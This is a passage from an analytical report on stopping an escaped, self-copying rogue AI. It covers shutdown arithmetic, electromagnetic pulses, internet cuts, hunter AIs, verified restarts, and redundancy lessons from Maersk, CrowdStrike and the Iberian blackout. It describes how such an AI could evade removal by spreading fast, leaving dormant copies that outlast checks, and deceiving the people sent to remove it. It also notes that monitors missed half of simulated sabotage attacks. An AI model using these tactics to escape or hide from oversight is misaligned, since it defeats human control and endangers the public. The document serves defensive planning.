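If a shutdown misses some copies, it buys time, and the amount depends on how fast the survivors multiply. Suppose the copies double every day and defenders remove 99% of them. The AI then needs log₂ 100, or about 6.6, doublings to regain its old numbers, which takes roughly a week. More generally, if the copies double every T days and defenders remove a fraction f of them, the delay is

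D = T × log₂(1 / (1 − f))

If the copies double every day, removing 90% of them gains defenders 3.3 days and removing 99.9% gains 10, so each tenfold reduction in surviving copies adds only 3.3 days. The doubling time matters more. Nobody knows what it would be for an escaped AI, and one day is just an illustration. Removing 99% would gain less than seven hours if the copies doubled every hour, and more than six months if they doubled every month.

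The formula assumes that the survivors multiply as fast as before, that defenders strike only once, and that new copies always have free hardware, including machines that defenders have cleaned and restarted. The last assumption follows Gruetzemacher's warning that lifting containment without neutralizing the AI recreates the original problem. If defenders could remove 99% of the copies every six days, they would gradually win, since the copies would multiply only 64-fold between strikes. This would work only if the AI didn't learn from earlier strikes, which seems unlikely.

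Keeping hardware off can change the result, but it matters which hardware. Suppose the AI occupies 10,000 machines out of a million that it could reach. As these fill up, its growth slows, and a standard equation for growth with a ceiling gives the number of copies after t days:

N(t) = K / (1 + (K/N₀ − 1) × 2⁻ᵗ)

Here K is the number of machines still available to the AI and N₀ is the number of copies at the start. The table compares four responses.

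| Response | Copies at the start | After one week | After two weeks |
|---|---|---|---|
| Do nothing | 10,000 | 564,000 | 994,000 |
| Remove 9,900 copies and restart the machines | 100 | 12,600 | 621,000 |
| Switch off those 9,900 machines and leave them off | 100 | 12,600 | 617,000 |
| Switch off 99% of all million machines, including those 9,900, and leave them off | 100 | 5,600 | 9,900 |

Leaving the occupied machines off makes almost no difference, because the AI has 990,000 others to move to. Switching off machines it hasn't reached yet does limit it. The AI still gets back to nearly its old size in two weeks, but it can't grow further until the hardware comes back on or it finds more. The owners of the 980,100 switched-off machines that never held a copy, presumably including some hospitals and banks, would also lose the use of their computers. If the AI had already filled every machine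 it could reach, leaving 99% of them off would hold it at 1% of its former size.

Backup power gives the copies at a site more time to spread after grid power is cut. If the copies double every 24 hours and the site stays connected to the network, 48 hours of fuel gives them time to double twice elsewhere, and 96 hours is enough for four doublings, to sixteen times as many. Cutting the site's network links before its power prevents this, provided that nobody misses one.

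The more copies there are, the less likely defenders are to eliminate them all. Suppose each copy has an independent 1% chance of escaping a shutdown. Defenders would then have about a 90% chance of eliminating every copy if there were ten, about 37% if there were a hundred, and almost no chance if there were 10,000. If the number of copies doubles every day, ten become 10,000 in about ten days.

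### When a shutdown works

Switching off power or data centers is most likely to work when defenders know where the AI is running, it has few copies and someone acts early. Gruetzemacher calls one such period the "self-exfiltration window", when a highly capable AI has just escaped its operators but hasn't yet spread or built up reserves, so it still depends on computers that people can identify. Colgan and colleagues see the strongest case for cutting power when a moderately dangerous AI runs on known hardware and can't quickly re-establish itself elsewhere. They add that some agents do seem able to move rapidly to almost any device, and they think cutting power is unlikely to work if an agent can move faster than people can detect it and order a shutdown.

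Whether companies shut systems down early depends partly on their incentives. Vermeer doubts that they would use a kill switch even where one is trivial to build, because they would lose money and an advantage over competitors. Those losses are certain, but an incident in its first hours may look like an ordinary software fault.

Barnett and colleagues list emergency measures that would allow more time for a shutdown. Investigators could trace a rogue AI to its hardware, for example through its internet address. Cloud providers, banks and online job markets could check that their customers are real people, which would make it harder for the AI to rent computers or earn money. Security teams could find and fix software weaknesses before the AI used them to spread, and governments could publicly urge people not to cooperate with it. Fail-safes in power grids, supply chains and stock markets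 could limit the damage meanwhile. Most of these measures have to be in place before the AI escapes. Even then, Barnett and colleagues think finding every copy could be very difficult or "effectively impossible".

A shutdown is much less likely to work once an AI has spread to personal computers or to countries that won't cooperate. Gruetzemacher describes a swarm of fairly simple agents that copy themselves across clouds and consumer devices. None of them is very capable, but there are too many to remove one by one. Vermeer calls a worldwide cutoff "almost impossible". Barnett and colleagues are unsure whether shutting down such a widespread AI is technically feasible. They suggest research into cutting off parts of the power grid, disabling electronics over wide areas with electromagnetic pulses, and using cyberweapons in that case.

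## Cutting the internet and disabling electronics worldwide

An AI that has spread to computers in many countries could survive the loss of every site that people know about. Some proposals therefore target machines everywhere, so nobody has to find the AI first. A RAND paper, *Evaluating Select Global Technical Options for Countering a Rogue AI* (Vermeer, 2025), examines three: damaging electronics with an electromagnetic pulse, shutting down the internet, and sending another AI after the rogue one. Vermeer complained to Vox, in *How to kill a rogue AI* (2026), that people "throw out these wild options as viable possibilities" without asking whether they would work or would cause as many problems as they solved.

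He chose options that might reach the whole world and that the United States could carry out alone and at short notice. That ruled out cutting power to particular data centers, bombing them, or using microwave weapons, which he thought would be hard to do on a global scale. He also assumes that officials have already established that the AI poses an imminent and catastrophic threat, so his analysis leaves out one of the most serious problems with these measures, the risk of using them on a false alarm.

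### Electromagnetic pulse

A nuclear weapon that explodes high above the Earth sends an electromagnetic pulse to the ground. The first part of the pulse peaks within a few billionths of a second and creates high voltages in wires and circuits. The second part resembles lightning. The third is much slower and drives currents through long power lines. Vermeer focuses on the first part because it can damage computers directly.

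The United States saw the effect in 1962, when it tested a weapon about 250 miles above the Pacific. In Hawaii, 900 miles away, the pulse set off burglar alarms, opened circuit breakers and knocked out more than 300 streetlights. The test provides little evidence of how modern computers would fare, because their circuits are more delicate but also better protected.

Vermeer takes most of the physics from Savage, Gilbert and Radasky (2010), in *The Early-Time (E1) High-Altitude Electromagnetic Pulse (HEMP)*, a report on what such a pulse could do to the American power grid. The standard figure for the strongest field on the ground is 50,000 volts per metre. In a wire one centimetre long, that produces about

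50,000 × 0.01 = 500 volts

which may be enough to destroy small components connected to it. Longer wires pick up more energy, so a device on a long cable is in more danger than one on a short cable.

Buildings weaken the pulse before it reaches the electronics inside. Vermeer cites an estimate from CISA's *Electromagnetic Pulse (EMP) Protection and Resilience Guidelines for Critical Infrastructure and Equipment* (2019) that a windowless building with metal siding reduces the field tenfold. The same centimetre of wire would then pick up about 50 volts. Masonry and concrete give less protection, but still a useful amount. Many devices also have some protection against static electricity, which helps against a pulse, though it is hard to predict how much. Other devices would stop working only until someone restarted them, and an AI stored on them could restart too.

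Vermeer concludes that without setting off a pulse, nobody can know how much damage it would do. Experts disagree even about the power grid, which they have studied much more than data centers. The Electric Power Research Institute (EPRI) found that the slow part of the pulse could black out an area the size of several states or larger, but none of the scenarios it evaluated led to a nationwide collapse. EDTF (2019), a US defense task force, objected that EPRI's tests gave much lower failure rates for protective relays, the more than one million devices that disconnect faulty equipment on the US grid.

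A regional blackout would not immediately stop data centers that have their own generators. Vermeer suspects that large computing facilities are also among the better shielded buildings. *The Closing Window* (2026), a study of how governments could lose the ability to restrain AI, notes that some data centers already have shielding against electromagnetic pulses. A pulse might therefore damage the power lines everyone depends on more than the computers it was meant to destroy.

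A worldwide pulse would also take a great many weapons. One explosion can affect more than a million square kilometres, but the field exceeds 75% of its maximum over only about 100,000, roughly the area of South Korea. The Earth has about 150 million square kilometres of land. Vermeer supposes, purely as an illustration, that a tenth of it needs a strong pulse:

150,000,000 × 0.1 = 15,000,000 square kilometres

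15,000,000 / 100,000 = 150 detonations

Covering all the land at that strength would take 1,500 explosions. The number would be much smaller if a weaker field were enough, or if the only targets were specific data centers. The explosions couldn't all happen at once, because the atmosphere needs time to recover between them, and nobody knows how long that takes. Computers cluster in cities, so a well-chosen tenth of the land might contain most of them. But an AI that lost 90% of its copies could still grow back if it had machines available elsewhere.

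Vermeer argues that a pulse would be a viable option only if four things were all true:

1. It would damage or disrupt enough of the electronics that the AI depends on.
2. The United States has enough suitable weapons and the means to deliver them.
3. The attack would do more harm to the AI's pursuit of its goals than to people's efforts to survive.
4. Other nuclear states would be unlikely to retaliate with their own arsenals.

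The fourth seems the hardest to secure at short notice. The attack would look like the start of a nuclear war to the countries underneath, and it would cripple their infrastructure. A warning might help if their governments believed it, but an AI that had compromised telecommunications could forge warnings or block them. The third depends on what the AI has in reserve. If it has shielded robots, or backups it can restore, the pulse could leave people without the computers, communications and power they need to fight it.

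Vermeer adds that if defenders can identify specific targets, less destructive measures, such as cutting power to a region, would probably be better. A pulse would then be useful only against an AI whose location is unknown, which is also the case that requires the most weapons. Gruetzemacher mentions one other possible use, when defenders can't coordinate with the people who control the infrastructure. Defenders could use a pulse without those people's cooperation, but they would still need the cooperation of everyone involved in launching a nuclear weapon.

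### Cutting the internet

Shutting down the internet would separate the AI's copies from each other and keep them from spreading to new machines, but it would leave the computers intact. Engineers designed the internet to keep working when parts of it fail, and there are few places where one cut would affect all of it. Vermeer considers disrupting the routing of traffic, the system computers use to look up names, and the physical connections.

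The internet consists of many thousands of separately run networks. Each one announces to its neighbours which addresses it can reach, and the others use these announcements to route traffic. A group of very large backbone providers connects the rest, and if all of them stopped announcing routes, nearly the whole internet would become unreachable. But most of these providers are probably based outside the United States, and no official list of them exists. The US government might be able to isolate the country by controlling the American providers, but it could not give orders to the others. Monitoring systems would also detect a failure on this scale and probably start to reverse it, and a capable AI might find other routes through smaller networks.

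Name lookup translates the name of a website into the numerical address that computers use. Twelve organizations run the 13 root name servers at the top of this system, with nearly 2,000 copies around the world. Nine of the organizations are based in the United States, and the others are in Sweden, the Netherlands and Japan. Vermeer thinks name lookup might be the easier target, since all 12 are in the United States or friendly countries. But many other servers keep their own copies of the root servers' information, so most lookups would still work for about a day after a shutdown.

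The AI may not need name lookup. People use names because numerical addresses are hard to remember, but a program can store the addresses. Vermeer calls the system "a solution to a human problem". Disabling name lookup, the cut the United States could most easily make, would therefore mainly affect people, who would lose access to websites while the AI kept using saved addresses.

Physical disconnection would be harder to get around, but there is far too much to disconnect. The Internet Society counts more than 1,500 internet exchange points, where networks exchange traffic, although another database lists only about 1,000 with more than one network connected. More than 600 submarine cables were in use or planned in early 2025, and submarine cables reportedly carry over 99% of traffic between continents. Disconnecting everything would take thousands of people at hundreds of sites and nearly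 unanimous international agreement. Traffic could still travel by satellite or over large companies' private cables.

A partial cut is more realistic. A few internet exchange points carry a disproportionate share of internet traffic, and Vermeer estimates that disabling the 10 to 20 largest and important groups of submarine cables would probably disrupt a significant majority of that traffic. Gruetzemacher argues that a partial cut can be useful, though he expects the AI to keep spreading.

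How much a partial cut would slow the AI depends on what it needs to send. Sending a one-terabyte model takes about 13 minutes at ten gigabits a second and about 22 hours at 100 megabits a second. A thousand-character instruction takes less than a thousandth of a second at either speed, not counting the signal's travel time. Losing the fast cables could therefore make copying between continents a hundred times slower while hardly affecting the AI's ability to coordinate its existing copies. Copying within a country or a single data center might not slow down at all.

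Only completely isolating a region would stop the AI's copies there from coordinating with copies elsewhere, and the copies inside would still be running. A copy that had already entered a power company's computers could continue to do damage there. The three cuts would, in Vermeer's words, "contain, but not eradicate" the AI, and people would have to organize its removal without the internet.

People would also have to manage without everything else that uses the internet. Vermeer's list includes payments, traffic control, public safety, military operations and the control systems of factories and utilities. Gruetzemacher warns that even a few days without digital infrastructure could cause enormous shocks to supply chains. One big advantage of a network cut over a pulse is that people can reverse it if it turns out to be a mistake, as long as they have only switched equipment off and not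 destroyed it.

### Sending another AI after it

Vermeer's last option is to use two kinds of specialized AI tools. The first, which he credits to his RAND colleague Edward Geist, is "digital vermin", programs skilled at breaking into computers. They would spread between machines, modify themselves to suit each one, and use up computing power, leaving less for the rogue AI. The second is a "hunter/killer" AI, which would look for the rogue AI on infected systems and remove it.

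Neither exists in the form he describes. The vermin would have to adapt faster than the rogue AI could remove them, and nobody knows whether they could. The vermin would also use computing power that the machines' owners might badly need in a crisis. Ideally, defenders could switch the vermin off afterwards, but the AI might find the off switch and use it first. Vermeer suggests that defenders might leave out the switch and deal with cleaning up the vermin later.

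The hunter could be hard to control because, to beat a rogue AI, it would need great skill at breaking into computers and perhaps as much independence as its opponent. Restrictions that keep it under human control could make it too weak to win, while removing them could create a second rogue AI. Vermeer says it is unclear whether a hunter could be both capable enough and controllable. But it could use whole data centers, while the rogue AI might have to steal computing power from scattered, defended machines.

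That advantage in resources is a good reason not to dismiss the idea. But a hunter is hardly a vector-agnostic defense, because it has to find and defeat whatever methods the rogue AI uses to hide and fight back. It must either be more skilled than the rogue AI or have enough computing power to make up for being less skilled, whereas a power cut works on an AI of any intelligence, as long as its computers need that power.

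Vermeer considers these tools more likely to work than a pulse or an internet shutdown, but still "highly speculative". He imagines using them first, then cutting the internet to limit further spread, with a pulse as the last resort. Gruetzemacher would start by cutting off what the AI needs, because a hunter can't do that quickly, and would use the hunter afterwards to clean up. His order seems better against an AI that is spreading fast, which can keep copying itself while the network is up. But a hunter that normally travels over the internet can't reach disconnected machines, so people would have to take it to them or reconnect them in small, closed groups.

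Vermeer concludes that existing tools are unlikely to stop an AI that has spread around the world. He recommends preventing this and making plans with other countries in advance. RAND's *Strengthening Emergency Preparedness and Response for AI Loss of Control Incidents* (2025) also calls for better international coordination, and for rapid, flexible containment measures. Prior agreement would help most with cutting the internet, where much of the difficulty is getting so many organizations to act at once. It would not make the effect of an electromagnetic pulse on a shielded building more predictable.

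### Removing the AI before restarting

Even if one of these measures stops the AI from acting or spreading, Gruetzemacher's warning about neutralization applies: if people restore the power and networks before removing the AI's copies, those copies can start running again. The danger may even be greater than before, because the AI could have learned from its failure how people respond.

Neutralization may be easy after an accident. If many AI agents were competing for resources through a shared system, for example, switching off that system might be enough. But an AI working against people could prepare for a shutdown by leaving dormant copies on devices that nobody thinks to check. Any copies still running in isolation could also try to deceive or persuade the people sent to remove them.

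Even a cooperative developer could have trouble proving that a model is gone. Companies normally train a model on many chips and save versions of it along the way, so many copies exist before anything goes wrong. *The Closing Window* calls the verifiable deletion of a model's weights "an unsolved problem". An inspector can confirm that a disk is empty but can't rule out that someone copied its contents to another one.

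Gruetzemacher discusses three ways to deal with this. The least costly is a verified restart, in which computers come back in a restricted "safe mode" and stay there until checks show the AI is gone. He suggests that data centers may benefit from a safe mode designed for this purpose, and that as much of the checking as possible should be automatic.

The quality of the checks is the weak point. Anthropic's tests of the automated monitoring it uses to catch sabotage by its own models give some indication of how hard the checks may be. According to Axios, the company ran 40 simulated attacks past the monitoring ten times each. Half were never caught, and only eight were caught every time. Those attacks involved suspicious activity, whereas a dormant copy does nothing until the checks are over, so inspectors would have to search the stored data itself, probably with software and equipment they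 could be sure the AI had never touched.

The search would also have to be almost perfect, because a single missed copy could multiply again. An AI would probably hide many of its copies the same way, so a check that missed one could miss them all. Repeating that check would not find them, but a check that worked on a different principle might.

Replacing the hardware avoids having to search it. Gruetzemacher thinks that new computers and network equipment would give nearly complete confidence that the threat was gone, but he doubts that anyone would pay for them unless the incident had come close to destroying humanity. The new machines would also need software and data, most of which would come from the old ones, and every file that people wanted to keep would have to be checked. If the shutdown had closed the chip factories, their own computers would need checking before the factories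 could reopen and the replacement could begin.

The remaining choice is to leave some of the measures in place indefinitely. Authorities might restore electricity but keep computer networks disconnected, including those linking consumer devices. If they had cut only the power, they could disconnect the networks before restoring it, so that any copy that restarted would be confined to its machine. Lights, refrigerators and water pumps could then work again, at least where people could run the grid without its usual communications.

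Indefinite disconnection avoids the need to find the hidden copies, but it can last only as long as people tolerate it. Gruetzemacher expects that the AI would stay quiet, which would make reconnecting very tempting. After a year without any sign of the AI, officials could not tell whether it was gone or waiting, while the harm from staying disconnected would be obvious every day. A verified restart faces the same pressure because the damage from the shutdown grows while inspectors carry out thorough checks, so they can keep searching only as long as everyone else can manage without the systems being checked.

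## Duplicating and dispersing essential systems

People can manage for longer without a system if they have another that does the same job. A second power station or a spare copy of a bank's records helps no matter what destroyed the first, so the owner doesn't need to predict the kind of attack. Keeping them far apart also helps, because an explosion or a flood affects only one area. To destroy ten distant sites with bombs, an attacker has to bomb each of them.

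Lightning hits transformers more or less at random, but an attacker picks the ones that matter most or looks for a weakness that all the spares share. A system with spares that has survived decades of accidents may never have faced either kind of attack.

### Baran's distributed network

The engineer Paul Baran's classic study of dispersal under attack came out of planning for nuclear war. In *Oral-History:Paul Baran* (2024), he recalls the fear that an attack would cut off missile base commanders, leaving them to choose between doing nothing and starting an all-out war. At RAND, Baran looked for a communications network that would still work after an enemy had destroyed much of it.

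In *On Distributed Communications*, Baran (1964) contrasted networks that route everything through one or a few centers with distributed networks, in which each station connects only to its neighbors. He measured survival by counting the stations in the largest group that was still connected after an attack. Stations in smaller groups counted as lost, even if their equipment was intact. He defined the redundancy level as the number of links divided by the minimum needed to connect all the stations.

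Baran then simulated attacks on 324 stations in an 18-by-18 grid, giving each station the same probability of destruction. If that probability is 0.5, about 162 stations survive whatever the network's design, but the design affects how many of them can still communicate with each other. Grids with little redundancy broke into disconnected parts under light attacks. At a redundancy level of 3 or 4, a surviving station had a very good chance of reaching the other survivors. Baran (1965), in *A Briefing on the Distributed Adaptive Message-Block Network*, concluded that such a network could keep good communications with perhaps half its stations destroyed, and that further redundancy "buys little".

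These networks absorb losses up to a certain point and then disintegrate. Mathematicians have since calculated that very large grids reach that point when about 41% of stations are destroyed if each connects to its four nearest neighbors (level 2), 50% if each connects to six (level 3), and 59% if each connects to eight (level 4). A defender who has lost 45% of a level-3 grid may therefore see few problems and still be close to losing the whole network.

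Destroying stations at random sounds like a model of accidents, but Baran argued that it was about the worst an enemy could do to a grid, where no station matters much more than another. One alternative was to cut the grid in two along a line crossing 32 links. If each weapon has a 50% chance of destroying its link, the enemy needs nine weapons per link, or 288 in all, to have a good chance of cutting every one:

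(1 − 0.5⁹)³² ≈ 0.94

Even then, almost half the stations would still be in one connected group.

The network also had to work without a headquarters. Each station sent a message on by whichever route had recently been fastest, or by the next best if that route was busy or destroyed. Baran tested this on 49 simulated stations that started with no information about each other, and within half a simulated second they were routing traffic efficiently. When he instead gave each pair of stations three fixed routes, even slight damage caused a marked loss of communication. Spares are much more useful if people can decide how to use them after learning what has survived.

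### Networks with hubs

Most real networks resemble an airline's route map, with a few hubs and many small airports. Albert, Jeong and Barabási examined how such networks hold up when nodes fail at random and when an attacker removes the best-connected nodes first, in *Error and attack tolerance of complex networks* (2000). They measured the average number of steps between two nodes and the point at which the network broke into small pieces.

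| Network | Random removal | Removing the best-connected nodes first |
|---|---|---|
| Simulation with hubs: 10,000 nodes, 20,000 links | No longer paths after losing 5% | Paths twice as long after losing 5%, breakup at 18% |
| Map of the internet: 6,209 networks | No longer paths after losing 2.5% | Paths more than three times as long after losing 2.5%, breakup at about 3% |
| Sample of the web: 325,729 pages | Slightly longer paths at first, then no change | Breakup at 6.7% |

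For the internet, 3% came to about 190 networks. Only about 0.33% of routers were out of order at any time, and the results of random removal suggest the internet could easily tolerate that. Its reliability in daily use therefore didn't show how well it would withstand an attacker with a good map of the network.

Albert and colleagues also simulated a network without hubs, in which each node had about four links. Removing the best-connected nodes lengthened its paths no faster than removing nodes at random, which supports Baran's reasoning about grids. They reported that the network broke apart after losing 28% of its nodes in both cases. That figure seems too low for random removal, because a network of this kind should hold together until 75% of its nodes are gone and the remaining ones average only one link each.

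The 3% figure may also make the internet look easier to break than it was. Each node on that map is a whole organization's network, which can include thousands of routers in many cities. An attacker with bombs would have to hit all of those routers to remove the node, although one who controlled the organization's administrators might disconnect them with a single instruction.

### When one cause disables every copy

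Baran (1962), in *On Distributed Communications Networks*, stated that the chance of losing every unit can fall exponentially as spares are added, but only if the units' failures are statistically independent. A common-cause failure violates that condition.

A simple formula gives an idea of how much this matters. Suppose each copy fails with probability q, and a fraction β of those failures have a cause that disables every copy. A handbook from the NRC, the US nuclear regulator, calls this the beta factor model. The probability splits into a shared part, βq, and a separate part, (1 − β)q. All n copies fail if the shared cause occurs or if each copy happens to fail separately, so the probability of losing everything is about

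P ≈ βq + [(1 − β)q]ⁿ

If four copies each fail with probability 0.1 and their failures are independent (β = 0), the probability P that all four fail is 0.1⁴, or 0.0001. If a tenth of each copy's failures are shared by all the copies (β = 0.1), P is 0.01 + 0.09⁴, or about 0.01, which is a hundred times higher. Adding four more copies would leave P at about 0.01, because the shared part doesn't depend on the number of copies. Reducing β to 0.01 would lower P to about 0.0011.

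Nuclear plants have kept records of shared failures for decades. *CCF Parameter Estimations, 2020 Update* (Ma and Kvarfordt, 2022) reports that in American plants between 1997 and 2015, about 2% of failures in a group of two components disabled both, and 0.25% of failures in a group of four disabled all four. The rate was much higher for some equipment, such as the moving screens that filter cooling water, where extreme environmental conditions raised the figure for a pair to 15%. Shared failures fell from about 33 a year in 1997–2001 to about 3 a year in 2017–2020.

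The four copies in the example would be far safer with a β of 0.25% than with a β of 10%. But pumps and screens fail together by accident, while an attacker searches for a cause that disables every copy and needs to find only one. Under attack, β could therefore be close to 1, even for equipment whose copies have never failed together by accident.

The NRC handbook has analysts look for shared environments, working conditions, designs or manufacturers, and maintenance. When the threat is a deliberate attacker, they should also look for shared personnel and passwords.

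| What the copies share | How one event can reach them all |
|---|---|
| Software | A single flaw or faulty update affects every machine that runs it |
| Supplier | Whoever controls the supplier's deliveries can reach all its customers |
| Operators | Crews with the same training make the same mistake or believe the same forged order |
| Location | One fire, flood or power cut affects the whole site |
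| Administrators | One stolen password or persuaded employee gives access to every copy |

### Maersk and CrowdStrike

The Danish shipping company Maersk lost most of its computers on June 27, 2017, to malware called NotPetya. It arrived through the update system of M.E.Doc, an accounting program common among companies doing business in Ukraine. According to Zeus News' *Serendipity intervened to rescue world’s largest shipping conglomerate in 2017*, the malware crippled Maersk's network within seven minutes and did most of its damage within an hour. The ships stayed under control, but booking systems and port terminal gates stopped working, so having ships and terminals all over the world didn't help much.

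The most serious loss was the domain controllers, servers that record who may use which parts of a network. By the usual account, Maersk had around 150 of them, and they constantly copied their data to each other so that any one could replace the rest. That was good protection against a broken disk, but not against all of them failing at once. The only one to survive was in Ghana, where a power cut had happened to take it offline. BTW Media's *The day global shipping lost its digital memory* cautions that this account comes from journalism, not an official forensic report.

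Maersk was lucky, but perhaps not extremely lucky. If each of 150 servers is independently offline 1% of the time, the chance that at least one is offline at a given moment is 78%. If each is offline 0.1% of the time, the chance is 14%. A company can raise that chance to 100% by deliberately keeping one copy disconnected.

The server in Ghana preserved Maersk's data, but the company's other machines were still encrypted. Microsoft broke the malware's encryption, but each device would have needed decrypting separately, which was impractical, Infosecurity Magazine's *#Infosec2025* (2025) reports. Maersk instead installed 4,000 servers, 45,000 PCs and 2,500 applications in ten days, according to ITPro's *Maersk rebuilt hefty IT infrastructure a mere 10 days after NotPetya attack*. Its chairman, Jim Hagemann Snabe, said that this would normally take six months and that business volume fell by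 only 20% in the meantime, according to CIO Dive. The attack cost Maersk $250–300 million. The company could recover so fast partly because its suppliers were still working, which they might not be after an attack on everybody.

A faulty update, not an attack, caused the outage of July 19, 2024. The American security company CrowdStrike released the update at 04:09 UTC, according to its *Preliminary Post Incident Review (PIR)* (2024), and withdrew it at 05:27, according to Computer Weekly's *CrowdStrike blames outage on content configuration update*. In those 78 minutes it crashed about 8.5 million Windows devices. Microsoft's *Helping our customers through the CrowdStrike outage* (2024) puts this at less than 1% of all Windows machines and attributes the wide disruption to how many of CrowdStrike's customers run critical services. Crashing the same number of randomly chosen machines would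 presumably have done much less harm.

Many of the affected organizations were mostly independent of each other. They had different owners and offices, and some were competitors, so a customer might reasonably have treated one as a backup for another. But they shared a supplier that could change the software on all their machines at once.

Withdrawing the update didn't repair the machines that had already crashed, and many had to be fixed by hand. CrowdStrike's *External Technical Root Cause Analysis* (2024) reports that about 99% of its Windows sensors were back online by July 29, ten days later. Recovery took that long even though the cause was known, a fix had been published and nobody was trying to obstruct the repairs. Releasing updates to a small group of machines first would catch many mistakes like this one, but it wouldn't stop an attacker who controlled the release system, or whose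 code did nothing until it had reached every machine.

### Different designs for the same job

The obvious remedy for a shared flaw is to use copies that work differently. Suppose, in the earlier example, that the owner replaces four identical machines with two pairs of different design. Each pair fails completely with probability 0.01 + 0.09², or about 0.018. If the two designs have nothing in common, the chance of losing both pairs is

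0.018 × 0.018 ≈ 0.0003

That is about thirty times better than four identical machines and needs no additional hardware. But if even 1% of failures in one design also affect the other, the probability rises to about 0.0013 and most of the improvement is lost.

It is hard to know how different two designs really are. The Sequoyah nuclear plant in Tennessee had backup pumps driven by electric motors and others driven by steam turbines, so that losing either power source would not stop them all. In 1998 both types failed because of the packing that seals the pump. According to the NRC handbook, buying from a second manufacturer doesn't guarantee a different design. Software has a similar problem. In 1986 the computer scientists John Knight and Nancy Leveson reported on 27 programs that different people had written to the same specification. The programs failed on the same inputs much more often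 than they would have if their errors had been independent, probably because some parts of the problem were hard for everyone.

Variety also gives an attacker more flaws to find. If there is a 10% chance that an attacker can break any given design, using two independent ones reduces the chance of losing everything from 10% to 1%, but raises the chance of losing at least half from 10% to 19%. This is a good trade for a power grid that can run on half its control systems, but not for a secret such as a cipher key, since an attacker who steals one copy doesn't need the others. Backups of secrets have to be few and well guarded, which limits how far their owner can disperse them.

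### Dispersed nuclear forces

Nuclear-armed states have long relied on dispersal against opponents who deliberately choose their targets. They put missiles on trucks and submarines so that no first strike could destroy them all. Baran described the attacker's burden as "the price of destroying n of n stations", that is, all of them.

Destroying every copy of a widely duplicated system is hard. Suppose a country has 100 mobile launchers, and the attacker has a 95% chance of finding and destroying each one, independently. On average five survive, and the chance that none survives is only 0.6%. Defenders trying to eliminate every copy of an AI have the same problem.

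Better sensors could weaken the protection that dispersal gives. The political scientists Keir Lieber and Daryl Press argued in 2017 that advances in accuracy and remote sensing were making nuclear forces much easier to find and destroy. Sceptics answer that a mobile launcher can move after it is seen. In the 20 minutes between a satellite image and a missile's arrival, a truck driving at 40 kilometres an hour could get anywhere within about 13 kilometres, an area of some 560 square kilometres, though roads and terrain narrow that down. The owner can also use decoys, tunnels and jamming, and submarines remain very hard to track in the open ocean.

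Neither side can prove its case without secret information, and the answer depends heavily on which country is hiding from which. A small force near its enemy's bases is easier to watch than a large one spread over a continent. The independence assumption can fail here too, because a new sensor that can penetrate one kind of camouflage exposes every launcher that uses it. A superintelligence might make launchers even easier to find without any new physics, just by interpreting existing satellite and radar data better.

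Deterrence is also an unusually easy test of dispersal, because a few surviving missiles may be enough to deter an attack. But a country left with only five of its hundred largest power stations would be in desperate trouble.

### Costs, and attacks that distance doesn't slow

The cost of dispersal depends on whether a system stores something or does something. Copying records is cheap. To keep meeting demand after losing a fraction f of its sites, a system needs a total capacity of

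1 / (1 − f)

times what it needs in normal conditions. A tolerance for losing one site in five takes 25% more capacity, losing half takes double, and losing 90% takes ten times as much. Most of that capacity stands idle in ordinary years, and a company that pays for it will find it hard to compete with one that doesn't. Many small sites may also cost more to run than one large site.

Baran's results suggest that communications are a favorable case for duplication and dispersal. With all stations intact, his simulated network worked nearly as well when its links were out of service about half the time, so its builders could save money by using links too unreliable for an ordinary network. Builders of hospitals and chip factories can't save money this way.

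Coordination is a more awkward problem. Separate sites have to agree on priorities and keep their data consistent, which is easiest to arrange through a central office with access to all of them. But losing that office could then disrupt every site, and an attacker who stole its passwords could get into all of them. Baran avoided this by giving every station a simple rule for forwarding messages that it could follow alone. It is harder to write such a rule for decisions like which hospital gets diesel when there isn't enough for all of them.

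Distance gives little protection against attacks that act everywhere at once, like a faulty update or a hidden instruction to fail on a certain date, or against attacks that spread by themselves. Bombing each extra site takes more effort, but malware that copies itself reaches the hundredth site without further work from the attacker. A signal in an optical fiber travels 20,000 kilometres, halfway around the world, in about a tenth of a second, so moving a backup to another continent protects it from floods and missiles but hardly at all from an intruder on the network. Diseases spread more slowly, at the speed of travelers, but isolation still matters more than distance in stopping them, including for people in refuges.

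Disconnecting a backup protects it much as distance protects a physical duplicate. A backup that connects for one hour a week is exposed less than 1% of the time, and its data is about three and a half days old on average. It may still contain malware that entered the system undetected before the last connection, so the owner needs several disconnected copies of different ages and a way to tell which is the newest clean one.

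## Keeping people alive without computers, networks or grid power

A government that cuts power or networks to stop an AI also cuts off its own hospitals and water pumps, so a shutdown is usable only if people can live through it. Gruetzemacher argues that leaders are more likely to order one if they know the harm would be manageable. If he is right, stocks of food and diesel make the threat of a shutdown more credible, even though they don't affect an AI directly. He prioritizes food, medicines and power, and adds that the public can't tell whether US plans are adequate for a nationwide loss of infrastructure.

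This is a plausible guess about how leaders would behave. But leaders who expect a shutdown to be bearable may also be quicker to order one on a false alarm.

The same preparation helps when the defenders didn't choose the shutdown. A hospital with two weeks of fuel can keep working whether the government, an AI or a storm cut the power. Such preparation helps much less against an attacker that harms people directly, for example with a pathogen.

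### What stopped first in Spain and Portugal

On April 28, 2025, at 12:33 Spanish time, all of mainland Spain and Portugal lost power. *Expert Panel Final Report 28 April 2025 Blackout in Spain and Portugal* (2026), from ENTSO-E, the association of European grid operators, attributes the blackout to a combination of faults that let the voltage in Spain rise too high. Generators disconnected to protect themselves, and each disconnection pushed the voltage up further. Three groups of generators totalling about 2,000 megawatts disconnected within 20 seconds. The grid operators had equipment that could have lowered the voltage, but they switched it by hand, and there wasn't time.

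Services then failed in roughly the order their batteries and fuel ran out. The timeline below draws on RIPE (2025), a forum for internet engineers; mobile network data in *From Vulnerability to Resilience* (Kehoe, 2025); and *When the lights went out* (Goiana-da-Silva, Madureira-Fonseca and colleagues, 2025), an account by Portuguese health officials and researchers.

| Time since the power failed | What stopped |
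|---|---|
| At once | Trains, lifts, traffic lights, electronic payments, and telephone and internet lines without batteries |
| Minutes | Electronic health records and prescriptions in Portugal |
| About 2 hours | Mobile data in many places; over 10% of Portuguese mobile users have no service at all |
| About 4 hours | Mobile calls in many places; over 90% of customers of DIGI, the worst-hit Portuguese network, have no signal |
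| About 5 hours | Nothing yet in the major Portuguese hospitals, but they report dangerously low generator fuel |
| 6 to 8 hours | Mobile failures reach their peak, with over a third of Portuguese users cut off |

Fuel was the weak point. Filling stations couldn't pump without electricity, and tankers got stuck in jams caused by dead traffic lights. As a result, some generators ran out of fuel, according to RIPE. In Portugal, police had to escort fuel deliveries. A generator with a day's fuel is therefore less of a safeguard than it seems if everyone else's generator needs refilling on the same day.

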